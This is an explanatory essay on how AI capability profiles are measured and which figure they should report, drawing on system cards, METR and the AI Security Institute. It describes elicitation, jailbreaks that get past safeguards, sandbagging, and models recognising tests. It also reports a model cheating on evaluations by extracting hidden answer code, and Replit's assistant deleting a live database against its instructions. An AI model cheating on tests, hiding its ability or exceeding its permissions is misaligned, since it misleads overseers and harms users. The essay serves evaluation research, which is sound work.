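# Which capability figure an AI capability profile should report: maximal elicited, typical-use or future-enhanced

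## What a capability profile is and what its figures can refer to

A capability profile describes what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do across several domains, with a level or score for each. Developers publish profiles when they release a model. Governments use them to judge how dangerous the model is, and companies use them to judge what work they can give it.

Profiles list several figures instead of one total because AI systems' abilities are uneven. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, describes systems that answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science yet struggle to count the objects in an image. Researchers call this pattern "jagged". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI systems with a well-educated adult in ten cognitive domains and finds a highly jagged profile. *Characterizing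 Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) argues for measuring the jaggedness itself.

A single score also predicts little. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) compares such a score to knowing that a high jumper cleared 85% of her attempts. Without the heights of the bars, nobody can say whether she will clear the next one. Knowing that she can jump two metres would be enough to predict this. The paper's profiles therefore cover 18 cognitive capabilities, such as memory and reasoning, and each test question is rated from 0 to 5 for how much of each capability it demands.

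Language models fail some easy questions and pass some hard ones, so no single difficulty separates their successes from their failures. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), which profiles 15 language models, therefore sets a model's level at the difficulty where it has a 50% chance of success. The 50% threshold is a choice, and a 90% threshold would give the same model a lower level.

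Safety is a further reason to keep the domains apart, as the security firm Irregular explains. Its *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* gives each kind of attack one or more sets of minimum requirements, and a model poses the risk if it meets any one set in full. A model that can only write deceptive emails is irrelevant to the threat of autonomous attacks on large corporate networks. It becomes relevant if it also gains basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving from machine to machine, but an average over all its skills could hide that change.

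### Who writes profiles and who reads them

Most public capability profiles come from developers, who publish them in documents called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November 2026, covers two models, Astra and the lighter Sol. Its capability chapter has three parts, on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the capacity to help improve AI systems). OpenAI grades models against levels it calls High and Critical. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), both models reached Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Astra was also the first model OpenAI has released to the public to reach High in self-improvement.

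That is the profile in its shortest form, and it is based on test scores. In one internal test, OpenAI used flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine that were made public between June and August 2026. Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts and Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for the older GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic uses different labels. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the model has "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but lacks "CB-2" capabilities, which concern novel ones. Readers cannot assume that CB-1 is equivalent to OpenAI's High.

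Government institutes and outside evaluators also write profiles or supply parts of them. Britain's AI Security Institute runs its own tests, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by that institute and by Apollo Research, a testing organisation.

The first reader of a profile is often the developer. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI described safeguards "adapted to each model's capability profile". The grant-maker Open Philanthropy says governments, regulators and society at large need robust measurements, and worries that current testing is too immature to provide them. Employers are another audience. Prunty and colleagues asked 410 employees in six occupational fields what their work demands, so that an organisation could match those demands to a system's profile. A regulator may need to know what the most skilled criminal could get a model to do, while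 an employer wants to know what its staff will get it to do.

### What stands between a model and its score

A *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, and today's AI models learn how to do this from data. A *system* combines one or more models with other components, such as a chat interface, so that people can use the models. A *scaffold*, which some writers call a "harness", is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Fine-tuning* is further training that adapts a trained model to a task or makes it more useful in general.

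*Inference compute* is the computation a model uses to answer. A model that works through many intermediate steps before answering uses more of it and often does better. Testers usually limit it with a *token budget*, where tokens are the units of text a model processes. They do so partly to limit cost, because providers charge by the token. OpenAI, for example, charges developers $40 per million tokens of Astra's output.

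*Elicitation* is work on prompts, tools, settings or fine-tuning to bring out what a trained model can do. It need not aim at the maximum. According to *Best Practice*, guidance for evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), elicitation aims at whatever level of performance the test is meant to capture, including ordinary real-world performance. An *enhancement* is an improvement to an already trained model that costs far less than training a new one. Better scaffolds, fine-tuning and extra inference compute can serve as either. For example, building a scaffold today to measure a model is elicitation, while a better scaffold that a company builds next year is an enhancement.

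*Safeguards* are measures that stop a deployed model from giving harmful help. They include training the model to refuse and adding classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers. A *capability threshold* is a level of capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger protections, such as OpenAI's High and Critical. Because tests are imperfect, a developer may act at a score below the one it believes is dangerous. The gap between the two scores is the *safety margin*, or "safety buffer".

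### Being unable, refusing and not being inclined

A model that gives no useful answer to a dangerous question may lack the knowledge or may be refusing to share it. Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products, Fable and Mythos. Mowshowitz explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that they differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. If Mythos answers a biology question and Fable declines it, Fable's score of zero on that question reflects its safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge.

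Tighter default restrictions can lower a model's typical-use figure even as its maximal elicited figure rises. GPT-6.2 Astra did much better than its predecessor at exploiting browser flaws. But OpenAI acknowledged, according to Infobae, that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cybersecurity work because the company had tightened the default restrictions.

Evaluators need to state whether a model's safeguards were on. To measure capabilities that safeguards would hide, developers sometimes test a "helpful-only" variant, which has reduced safety training. Anthropic used one to test how well Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Refusals are also less permanent than inability, because users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around the safeguards. A successful jailbreak gets the model to do what it had refused to do.

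Capability also differs from *propensity*, the tendency to use a capability. A model may be able to break into a server but never do so unless someone asks. Bengio and colleagues define alignment as the propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and OpenAI covered alignment and dangerous capabilities in separate chapters of the GPT-6 Astra card. Propensity can still lower a capability score, because some models may perform below their abilities on an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. This risk is hard to dismiss when models can tell that they are being tested, and OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra.

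### The three reference points

Lee Cronbach's textbook *Essentials of Psychological Testing* distinguishes tests of maximum performance, such as intelligence tests, in which people try to do as well as they can, from tests of typical performance, such as personality questionnaires, which measure what people ordinarily do. The distinction also applies to AI. But a tester can give a model new tools or retrain part of it, and other people will keep doing so after the test, so a figure can also refer to what the model could do after future enhancements.

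A *reference point* is the set of conditions that a capability figure describes: who uses the model, with what tools, on what budget and at what date. There are three main candidates for a profile:

- *Maximal elicited capability* is the best performance that skilled testers find within a stated effort and with today's methods.
- *Typical-use capability* is the performance that ordinary users get from the model as its provider offers it to them.
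- *Future-enhanced capability* is the performance that evaluators expect the same model to reach by a stated date through later enhancements.

To state the differences exactly, let P(t, m, c, u, b, d) be model m's performance on task t, such as its chance of success, in configuration c, with user u, budget b and date d. Most of these terms have an obvious basis in practice. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and user expertise as things that substantially change a model's performance.

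The configuration c covers prompts, scaffold, fine-tuning and safeguards. It also covers how a provider runs the model, because providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns. Because c includes fine-tuning, m stays fixed as the model at the end of its developer's training.

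Now let R(e, d) be all the combinations of configuration, user and budget that someone can reach with effort e at date d, and let A(d) be the combinations in actual use. Then:

- Maximal figure = the highest value of P over R(e, d).
- Typical figure = the average of P over A(d), with each combination weighted by how often it occurs.
- Future figure = the highest value of P over R(e, d′), the combinations expected to be within reach at a later date d′.

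The maximal figure has no definite value until somebody states the elicitation effort. A week's work by two engineers and a year's work by a state agency give different sets R and probably different maxima. The effort can imitate a particular adversary. For example, the AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* uses elicitation to model attackers who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. The typical figure similarly depends on whose use is averaged, such as that of all subscribers to a chatbot or that of professional programmers. Researchers can study ordinary use directly with an *uplift study*, an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without an AI system.

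In principle, the typical-use figure is at or below the maximal figure, because an average cannot exceed the highest value. This holds as long as the testers' effort could reach every combination in actual use. The future-enhanced figure is at or above the maximal figure if everything achievable today remains achievable.

Measured figures do not necessarily satisfy this. Testers try only some of the combinations in R, so their result is at best a lower bound on the true maximum. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the performance measured in a test and the performance that better elicitation would have produced. Among millions of users, some may find a method that no tester tried. The future figure has a different weakness, because R(e, d′) is a forecast and nobody can test it yet.

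A recent result shows how many of these terms a headline can leave out. The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke in on all 12 attempts. In budget terms, the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 in tokens, and the median run took about 15 hours and $168. The tested configuration lacked the public version's safeguards. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* adds that no security team was defending the network and that a technical error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

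This is a maximal figure, for a task somewhat easier than one involving a defended network. The institute presented it as a minimum and expects the true capabilities to be higher. The figure does not describe what an ordinary subscriber would get from the public version, which has safeguards meant to block such requests.

### One task, five attempts

Even under fixed conditions, the same test runs can support very different claims. Suppose a model solves a task in 60% of attempts, and the attempts are independent. In five attempts, it has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.4^5) and about an 8% chance of succeeding every time (0.6^5).

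The same runs can produce a score of 99%, 60% or 8%, depending on how the evaluator counts successes. The 99% is the share of tasks the model solved at least once in five attempts, called "pass@5", and it supports a claim of high capability because it shows that the solutions are within the model's reach. The 60% is the average success rate across attempts, and the 8% is the share of tasks solved in all five, which supports a claim of low reliability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to document which method they used, since the choice changes what they are measuring.

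The 99% figure is for five attempts, which together use about five times the budget (b in the notation above) of one attempt. It also requires somebody to be able to tell which attempt worked. This is easy when success means getting into a server, but hard when it means producing a sound plan for a laboratory experiment.

The effect of repetition also depends on whether attempts are independent. Suppose a model always solves six of ten tasks and never solves the other four. Its average is again 60%, but it solves 60% of the tasks at least once in five attempts and the same 60% every time. The 53.5% in OpenAI's browser test is therefore not enough to work out how often Astra would succeed with five tries at each flaw, which would require a separate success rate for each flaw.

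Choosing between a maximal and a typical figure is separate from choosing whether to count success "at least once" or "every time". For example, an ordinary user can retry after a failure, while an expert intruder who will set off an alarm at the first mistake needs a model that works every time. A profile therefore has to state both the reference point and the way of counting.

People who test models disagree about which reference point to use. The AI Security Institute holds that finding dangerous capabilities requires testing at the upper limit of a model's abilities. Others put typical use first because they think a profile should describe what people actually get. A third group thinks the profile should predict what the same model will do once others have improved it.

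## The case for reporting the most a model can be made to do

CSIS describes a test for dangerous capabilities as measuring what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. Supporters of reporting the maximal elicited figure have in mind the actor who would do the most harm. They include the AI Security Institute; METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI models can do on their own; and Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices for AI Lab Watch.

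### The attacker argument

A typical-use average can hide rare successes. Suppose a million people use a model, and only ten of them can get it to help with a serious attack, which then works 80% of the time. Averaged over all users, the success rate is 0.0008%. That figure is correct, but it would falsely reassure readers, because any one of those ten people can cause the harm.

Attackers also choose their own configuration. METR points out in its 2024 guidelines for capability elicitation that somebody may fine-tune or otherwise modify a model before misusing it. That person could be a thief, an employee of the developer or, if the developer publishes the model's weights (its learned numbers), anyone. Even when outsiders can't fine-tune the model, users of a popular product will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to predict what the cleverest users will achieve. According to Stein-Perlman's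 *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024), users are better at drawing out a model's capabilities than a company's own testers, because they have far more time in total and can use techniques invented after release.

Another of METR's reasons is that a developer could adjust a model so that it fails the particular tasks in an evaluation but keeps most of the underlying ability. Evaluators who actively try to bring out the ability make this harder.

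An underestimate can also be harder to correct than an overestimate. The AI Security Institute calls avoiding underestimation a key priority. METR, in an example protocol that accompanies its guidelines, recommends very conservative thresholds because a developer can deal with a false alarm fairly easily, by pausing to build a better test before it pays for expensive protections. A developer that has already released the weights has no such remedy for an underestimate. But pausing to retest works only if the developer designs the second test honestly, and METR warns that developers would face intense pressure to design it to give the result they want.

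The argument therefore concludes that a claim that a model cannot do something needs, at the least, testers who tried as hard as the attacker would. One success by anyone shows that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that these testers, with these tools, did not get it to work. In the notation of the previous section, let R_T be the combinations of configuration, user and budget within the testers' reach and R_A those within the attacker's. If R_T contains everything in R_A, the highest performance over R_T is at least as high as the highest over R_A, so a low maximum for the testers limits what the attacker can get. That limit is not guaranteed if the attacker has even one combination that the testers lacked. The testers must also find the best combination within their own reach, and whether testing can ever prove that they have is a separate problem.

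The argument does not require a huge effort every time. If a careless test finds the dangerous capability, that is enough to raise the alarm. Stein-Perlman also accepts weak elicitation when a model is far enough below the danger level to leave a large safety margin. He still wants developers to use fine-tuning, basic tools and chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step, because these methods can make an enormous difference. His example is Meta's CyberSecEval 2, a set of cybersecurity tests that involved no elicitation. When Google's Project Naptime applied basic techniques, the score on one class of tests rose from 5% to 100%.

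### How testers bring out a capability

Testers usually begin with a model that does not refuse. Stein-Perlman asks for a helpful-only model with no filters on its requests and answers. Outside evaluators depend on the developer to provide such a model. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version.

For tools and scaffolding, METR's guidelines call for at least step-by-step reasoning, a command line whose output the model can read, and some way to manage long tasks, since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. They also call for the best scaffold available. Readers cannot judge a company's secret scaffold, so Stein-Perlman suggests that the company also run the same model in the strongest relevant open-source scaffold and compare the scores.

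The best scaffold for a model is not obvious. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no clear advantage for Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex over METR's general-purpose scaffolds, even though both companies had optimised their scaffolds for their own models. It compared time horizons, meaning the length of task, in the time it takes skilled people, that a model completes half the time. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, which are recalculations on randomly redrawn results. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. One likely reason the commercial scaffolds did no better is that people mostly use them interactively and check the work along the way, whereas METR's tasks leave the model on its own. Early measurements also suggested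 that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so a tester who uses one scaffold for every model may underrate some of them.

Testers then adjust the prompts and settings. They can encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts, rewrite ambiguous instructions, change the format, or let the model reason for longer. They can make these changes by hand or have another language model propose them. Testers also have to set a compute budget. METR's protocol allows each task at least twice the cost of the human labour it would replace, so a task that costs $500 in wages gets at least $1,000 of computation.

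Testers can check whether a token budget is too small by raising it. When METR gave Opus 4.5 in Claude Code 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, its time horizon barely changed. But that result does not carry over to other tests. The AI Security Institute found in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computation changes the measured capability of AI agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve.

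Testers may also give the model several attempts. If an attacker could retry in practice, as is often the case in coding, Stein-Perlman would count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds. For other threats, he allows either repeated attempts or weaker methods such as best-of-n and self-consistency. In best-of-n, the tester or a program picks the best of several answers, while self-consistency uses the model's most frequent answer. Extra attempts can also give early warning of what the model will soon be able to do in a single attempt.

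Fine-tuning is the most demanding step, and advice differs most about it. METR asks for at least enough fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and pursue a goal. Stein-Perlman agrees, but lists further training on tasks similar to the test as a bonus. A commenter on his post objected that machine-learning researchers routinely use such training to find a model's best performance on a task, and that leaving it out suggests the tester does not want to know. The objection is strongest for models with public weights, because anyone can fine-tune them. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that developers find prompting more convenient because they can use one helpful-only model to evaluate many capabilities, whereas they have to repeat capability-specific fine-tuning for each one.

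The AI Security Institute put its elicitation methods into a checklist in 2025. It had found that elicitation was part science and part craft, and that tricks for one model or task often failed on another. Its researchers now establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They also report failed experiments so that colleagues do not repeat them. The institute still regards its norms for the more intuitive parts of the work as evolving.

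### Spurious and real bottlenecks

No team can try every elicitation method, so METR's guidelines suggest that evaluators do some basic elicitation, read the records of failed runs, and judge whether a little more work would have fixed each failure. This is meant to estimate how well the model would perform after a moderate elicitation effort, without evaluators having to do all of that work first.

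A "spurious" bottleneck is one that a small amount of training, a better scaffold or a bug fix would remove on almost any task. Examples are a program that accidentally cuts off the end of the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and a model that submits an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. For problems with the model's habits, METR's test is whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake. The mistake should also recur in the same direction, as when a model always underestimates how hard a task is.

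A "real" bottleneck has no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or lose track of information from earlier in a long task. Nobody knows in advance whether better tools would help.

The distinction matters in the final test, where evaluators should still correct every spurious failure but must leave real ones. They can correct a spurious failure by fixing the problem and rerunning the task, by patching it and continuing from that point, or by counting the run as a success. They should make an honest attempt to overcome real failures on practice tasks. METR also describes "tradeoffs", where a fix for one task causes problems on others. For example, a model that checks every step may run out of budget, but if it checks less it will make more mistakes elsewhere. Evaluators can either fix tradeoffs as they would spurious failures or work on them during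 practice and then accept the final result.

How evaluators treat spurious failures can change a score substantially. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks, fails 24 for spurious reasons and fails 36 for real ones. Its raw score is 40%. If the evaluators count the spurious failures as successes, the score becomes 64%. If they fix the problems and rerun those 24 tasks, and the model solves half of them, the score is 52%. Rerunning takes more work but gives the most accurate figure, because a model that refused a task might not have been able to do it.

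People with a stake in the result could abuse this much discretion. METR therefore lets a third party read the records and check the reason given for each failure. If excluding or rerunning tasks makes the score significantly lower, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. It also describes a test of the whole procedure, using a "password-locked" model trained to perform worse unless given a certain password. Competent evaluators should get about the same score with or without the password.

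When METR published the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation by this method or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as it expected. It called the recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The sorting of failures is most doubtful in the cases that matter most, because a failure that looks real to one team may be fixable with a technique that another team knows.

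### Why testers split their tasks

Trying many prompts and reporting the best score can overstate a model's ability. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and every prompt gives the model a 50% chance on each task. By luck alone, the scores will vary with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 50). The best of the 20 scores will be on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 63%. Reporting that score would overstate the model's ability by about 13 points, because the same prompt would score about 50% on new tasks.

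The remedy is to tune on some tasks and report the score on others. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls the failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Drawing on the British institute's protocol, it recommends three separate sets:

- An exploratory set of perhaps two to five tasks, on which testers experiment by hand and get a feel for how the model behaves.
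- A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, on which they compare prompts, settings and other choices.
- An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which they do not look at until the tuning is complete and which alone supplies the reported score.

No task may appear in more than one set. METR's protocol likewise uses its public tasks as a starting point for development and its unpublished ones for the final test. Keeping tasks private also helps prevent memorisation, since a model's training data may include published solutions.

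Tuning too closely to a small set of tasks (overfitting) can lead evaluators to underestimate a model's ability as well as overestimate it. A scaffold full of special rules for the practice tasks may do worse than a plain one on new tasks. METR therefore suggests that evaluators also try a less tuned version if the practice score is much higher than the final test score. If that version does better on the final tasks, the tuning has hidden some of the model's ability.

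The split makes the measured success rate less precise. With 100 tasks, an evaluation set of 25 gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points for a model that succeeds half the time, compared with 5 points if all 100 are used for evaluation. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, because the absolute number of tasks available for exploring and tuning is usually what matters. A tester with thousands of tasks can use a much smaller share for tuning.

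### Objections to a maximal figure

A maximal figure depends on how much effort evaluators put into eliciting it, which is a fair objection to reporting one. METR designed its protocol for a small team with about a month and a few million dollars. The protocol's test is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" raise the score, not whether any improvement is possible. METR acknowledges that a team trying 100 strategies might find one that brings a large gain within a week.

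This objection applies only to a figure reported without its test conditions. A profile can include how long the testers worked, what skills they had, how much they spent and whether they fine-tuned the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the settings they tried, the ones they discarded and the reasons for their final choice. With that record, readers can at least see which attackers the test doesn't cover.

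Inflated scores are harder to deal with, because separate task sets protect against lucky prompts but not against a model that cheats. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) when it discarded them, and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. The last figure is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably, and METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement.

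A tester told to report the highest number would choose 270 hours, which would mislead readers because an attacker who wants new malware has no answer key to steal. "Best performance" must therefore mean the best performance that counts as doing the task, and someone has to judge what counts. The ability to break into a test environment is still worth reporting, but under cybersecurity. Elicitation may also encourage cheating, since METR believes that the prompts in a scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect how often it happens. The problem extends beyond one model and one tester. The AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

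Evaluators who discard suspicious successes can underestimate a model's capability. A developer could also make a dangerous model look safe by calling its successes memorised or accidental. METR therefore wants specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, before anyone excludes a task for memorisation, and does not consider an unusually high score sufficient.

The last objection is that a high figure may describe conditions that no attacker can reproduce. The Zero Energy result is open to this objection because a criminal could afford the runs but might not be able to get the model without its public safeguards.

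Stein-Perlman separates what the model can do without safeguards from what people can get out of it as the company deploys it. Testers measure the second with the safeguards on, and he wants a safety margin there too. A developer should either assume that users can get past a safeguard or show that they cannot, given how the developer controls and monitors access. Showing that they cannot is hard. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests, against the best-defended systems. A government institute's success does not show that an ordinary criminal could do the same, but it makes it hard to claim that no attacker could.

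### Setting the effort by the attacker

Defenders of the maximal figure can answer much of this by tying the elicitation effort to an actor in a threat model, which is an account of who might cause a harm, how, and with what resources. The AI Security Institute already models different kinds of attacker in this way. Redwood Research describes comparing the labour and skills of, for instance, a developer's red team (testers who act as attackers) with those of lone-wolf terrorists.

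On this approach, a test for misuse of a chatbot should keep the safeguards on and let skilled testers try to defeat them. For theft of the weights, the test should remove the safeguards and include fine-tuning, because a thief could do both. Stein-Perlman adds that the effort needed to test for misuse also depends on how deep users' access to the system is and whether the developer could correct a mistake after release. The reply gives "maximal" a definite meaning and excludes conditions the actor could never obtain. A profile may then need more than one maximal figure for the same domain.

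Setting the effort this way still requires an estimate of the attacker's resources, and evaluators have little evidence to base one on. Their own resources may end up determining the estimate. For example, a company that has a month for testing may be tempted to conclude that attackers also have a month. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) says that developers base their assessments on threat modelling, usually with help from experts in the field, but that resource constraints also influence which methods they use.

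Comparing one team with one attacker also ignores how many attackers there may be. If 10,000 people each spend ten hours trying to get round a model's safeguards, that is 100,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work, which few red teams can match. Once one of those people publishes a method that works, people with no skill can copy it, so a lone attacker isn't limited to his own resources.

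Skills are also hard to match. Professional testers may know more about prompts and scaffolds than a terrorist, but less about handling a pathogen. Another commenter on Stein-Perlman's post pointed out that many threats involve a person working with a model, and that the pair is sometimes much stronger than either alone. If so, testing the model alone can miss the danger, however carefully the testers have tuned it.

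Attackers also improve, so any reported figure goes out of date. Stein-Perlman thinks developers should repeat their evaluations about every three months while a model is in use, or more often if progress is fast or the safety margin is small.

### What METR advises in 2026

METR was still following the practice it described in 2024 when it compared scaffolds in February 2026. It looked for tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did far worse than METR's usual scaffolds and read the records of those runs. The scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. It also used a language model to scan every run for cheating and reviewed the flagged runs by hand.

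But METR no longer bases its judgements on such scores alone. Its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 also used the model's reasoning records and, as METR acknowledged, OpenAI's assertions about elicitation and expected capabilities. Because its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol was so uncertain, METR relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. An outside tester who cannot be sure of having matched the developer's elicitation effort has to rely partly on what the developer reports.

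METR's current advice also covers models that cause harm without anyone asking them to. The attacker argument fits this danger badly because there is no human attacker whose budget could set the effort. In June 2026, METR still considered capability the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control, but it expects alignment to matter more as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes work on testing whether AI systems might take catastrophic actions in practice, rather than whether they are able to.

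Its proposal for developers, *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, asks for evidence from inside the companies. It covers incidents involving a developer's own AI agents, whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment, how much automation is speeding up research, and whether the developer's agents could do serious harm without being caught. The last question is still about the most a model can do, but the answer depends as much on the company's monitoring as on the model.

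## The case for reporting what ordinary users get

Most people who use a model are neither experts nor attackers. The case for reporting typical-use capability starts from what these people get out of a model, rather than from what expert testers can show a determined attacker might get. It draws on research into how people use AI systems, a Princeton University group's measurements of the reliability of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools), and a field-testing programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

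### Why ordinary use matters

The argument begins with the number of people involved. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, cite surveys suggesting that one in six American adults consults an AI chatbot about health at least once a month. (LLMs are the large language models behind these chatbots.) Both the benefit to these people and the harm from bad advice depend on what they themselves get from the chatbot.

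AI systems can do damage in ordinary use, without any attacker. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several cases. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and a New York City chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. All three had looked capable in internal assessments.

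These cases don't show how the damage from ordinary failures compares with the harm from deliberate misuse. One successful biological attack could do more harm than a very large number of mistaken purchases. So the argument is strongest for readers who deal with frequent harms, such as hospitals, employers and consumer regulators.

A best-case score can mislead these readers. It overstates a model's benefits if users can't get the answers that testers got, and its dangers if most people who would misuse it are no more skilled with it than other users. It also leaves out how often the model fails, which anyone deploying it needs to know.

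### Medical advice from a chatbot

Bean and colleagues measured the difference directly. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill in everyday life and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions relevant to each one.

Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults in Britain worked through one or two scenarios each. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

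When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as these users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

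In conversation with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 65.7% to 73.2% of cases, depending on the model, partly because people left out symptoms. The researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later.

People also did little better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while 38.7% of the conditions in people's final answers were correct. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, the model advised one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

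Scores on exam questions did not predict these failures. The researchers also tested the models on MedQA questions, which are based on medical licensing exams, about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

People in the control group did better without the chatbot, but a reader who saw only the 34.5% figure might conclude that the chatbot helped modestly. A typical-use figure therefore needs a second figure for similar people working without the model, which an uplift study provides.

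The size of the gap is uncertain. The models working alone received the whole scenario at once, whereas people had to decide what to pass on. The participants were also reading about an illness, not suffering from one, and the scenarios covered common conditions. On the other hand, the researchers asked the models the questions without any elicitation, so the maximal figure could be higher than the one they measured. All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether real users would benefit or the gap would only grow.

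### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of experiment to study a dangerous capability. The study recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI.

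The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

This null result leaves open whether AI made a difference. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They estimate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

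Other measures were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across the later tasks. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

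The trial only partly reflects ordinary use. Its participants were inexperienced, but the models ran without the safety classifiers that ordinary users would face. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain. The trial could therefore overstate what ordinary users would achieve. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI and could not study outside the sessions, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

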